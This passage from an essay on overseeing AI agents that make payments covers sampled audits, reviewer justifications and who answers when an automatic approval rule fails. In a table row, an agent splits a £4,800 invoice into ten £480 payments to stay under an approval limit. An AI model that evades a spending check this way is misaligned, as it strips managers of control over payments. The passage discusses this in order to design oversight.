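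Checking a sample afterwards takes less of a reviewer's time and can cover approvals by both people and rules. If 20 of 2,000 approved payments were wrong, a random sample of 100 would have about a 64% chance of including at least one of them. Repeated samples could show that a rule was getting less reliable. But a sample can't stop a payment that has already gone to a fraudster, so it is better suited to actions the company can reverse, such as changing an internal document. Large payments to new suppliers deserve a review in advance.

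Asking reviewers to explain approvals as well as rejections would remove the reward for approving quickly. At 30 seconds each, explaining 200 payments would take all of the reviewer's 100 minutes, so a company would have to ask for reasons only on harder choices. The trial of analysts also suggests that people may repeat the agent's argument as their own. A more useful form could ask which alternative the reviewer considered and what she checked herself, much as KIberblick recommends for technical decisions. Turner suggests instructing the agent to point out its choices and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. That would give the reviewer something to consider before she gives a reason.

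### Who answers when a rule approves

When a rule approves a payment, nobody has judged that payment, but people chose the rule and the system that applies it. For example, a manager might let an agent pay existing suppliers up to £500 without asking. The table gives inferences about who should explain a failure first, who may not be the person legally liable.

| What goes wrong | Who should answer first |
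|---|---|
| A fraudster sends a £450 invoice in a real supplier's name | The manager, for accepting that the rule wouldn't detect this |
| The agent splits a £4,800 invoice into ten payments of £480 | The manager, for a limit that ignored totals, and the developer, if the agent was designed to avoid asking |
| The software approves £700 despite the limit | Whoever built or maintains the check |
| The software reuses an approval for an invoice that was different | Whoever chose which details had to match |

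In the last case, blaming the original approver would be unfair, since she approved a different invoice. The ledger in *Guarded Commits* would help her, because it records her decision and the method the software used to treat the two invoices as equivalent. It also identifies the rule behind each automatic approval. An organisation would need to add the name of the person responsible for each rule, and update the name when that person leaves.

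Responsibility is less clear when users create rules by clicking a button such as "always allow" in the middle of a task. The user authorises many actions after seeing only one. It is fair to hold her responsible for the range of actions described to her, but not for a broader permission hidden in the settings. If the button was labelled "allow payments to this supplier" and the agent later changed the supplier's bank account, she could reasonably say that she had never approved that change.
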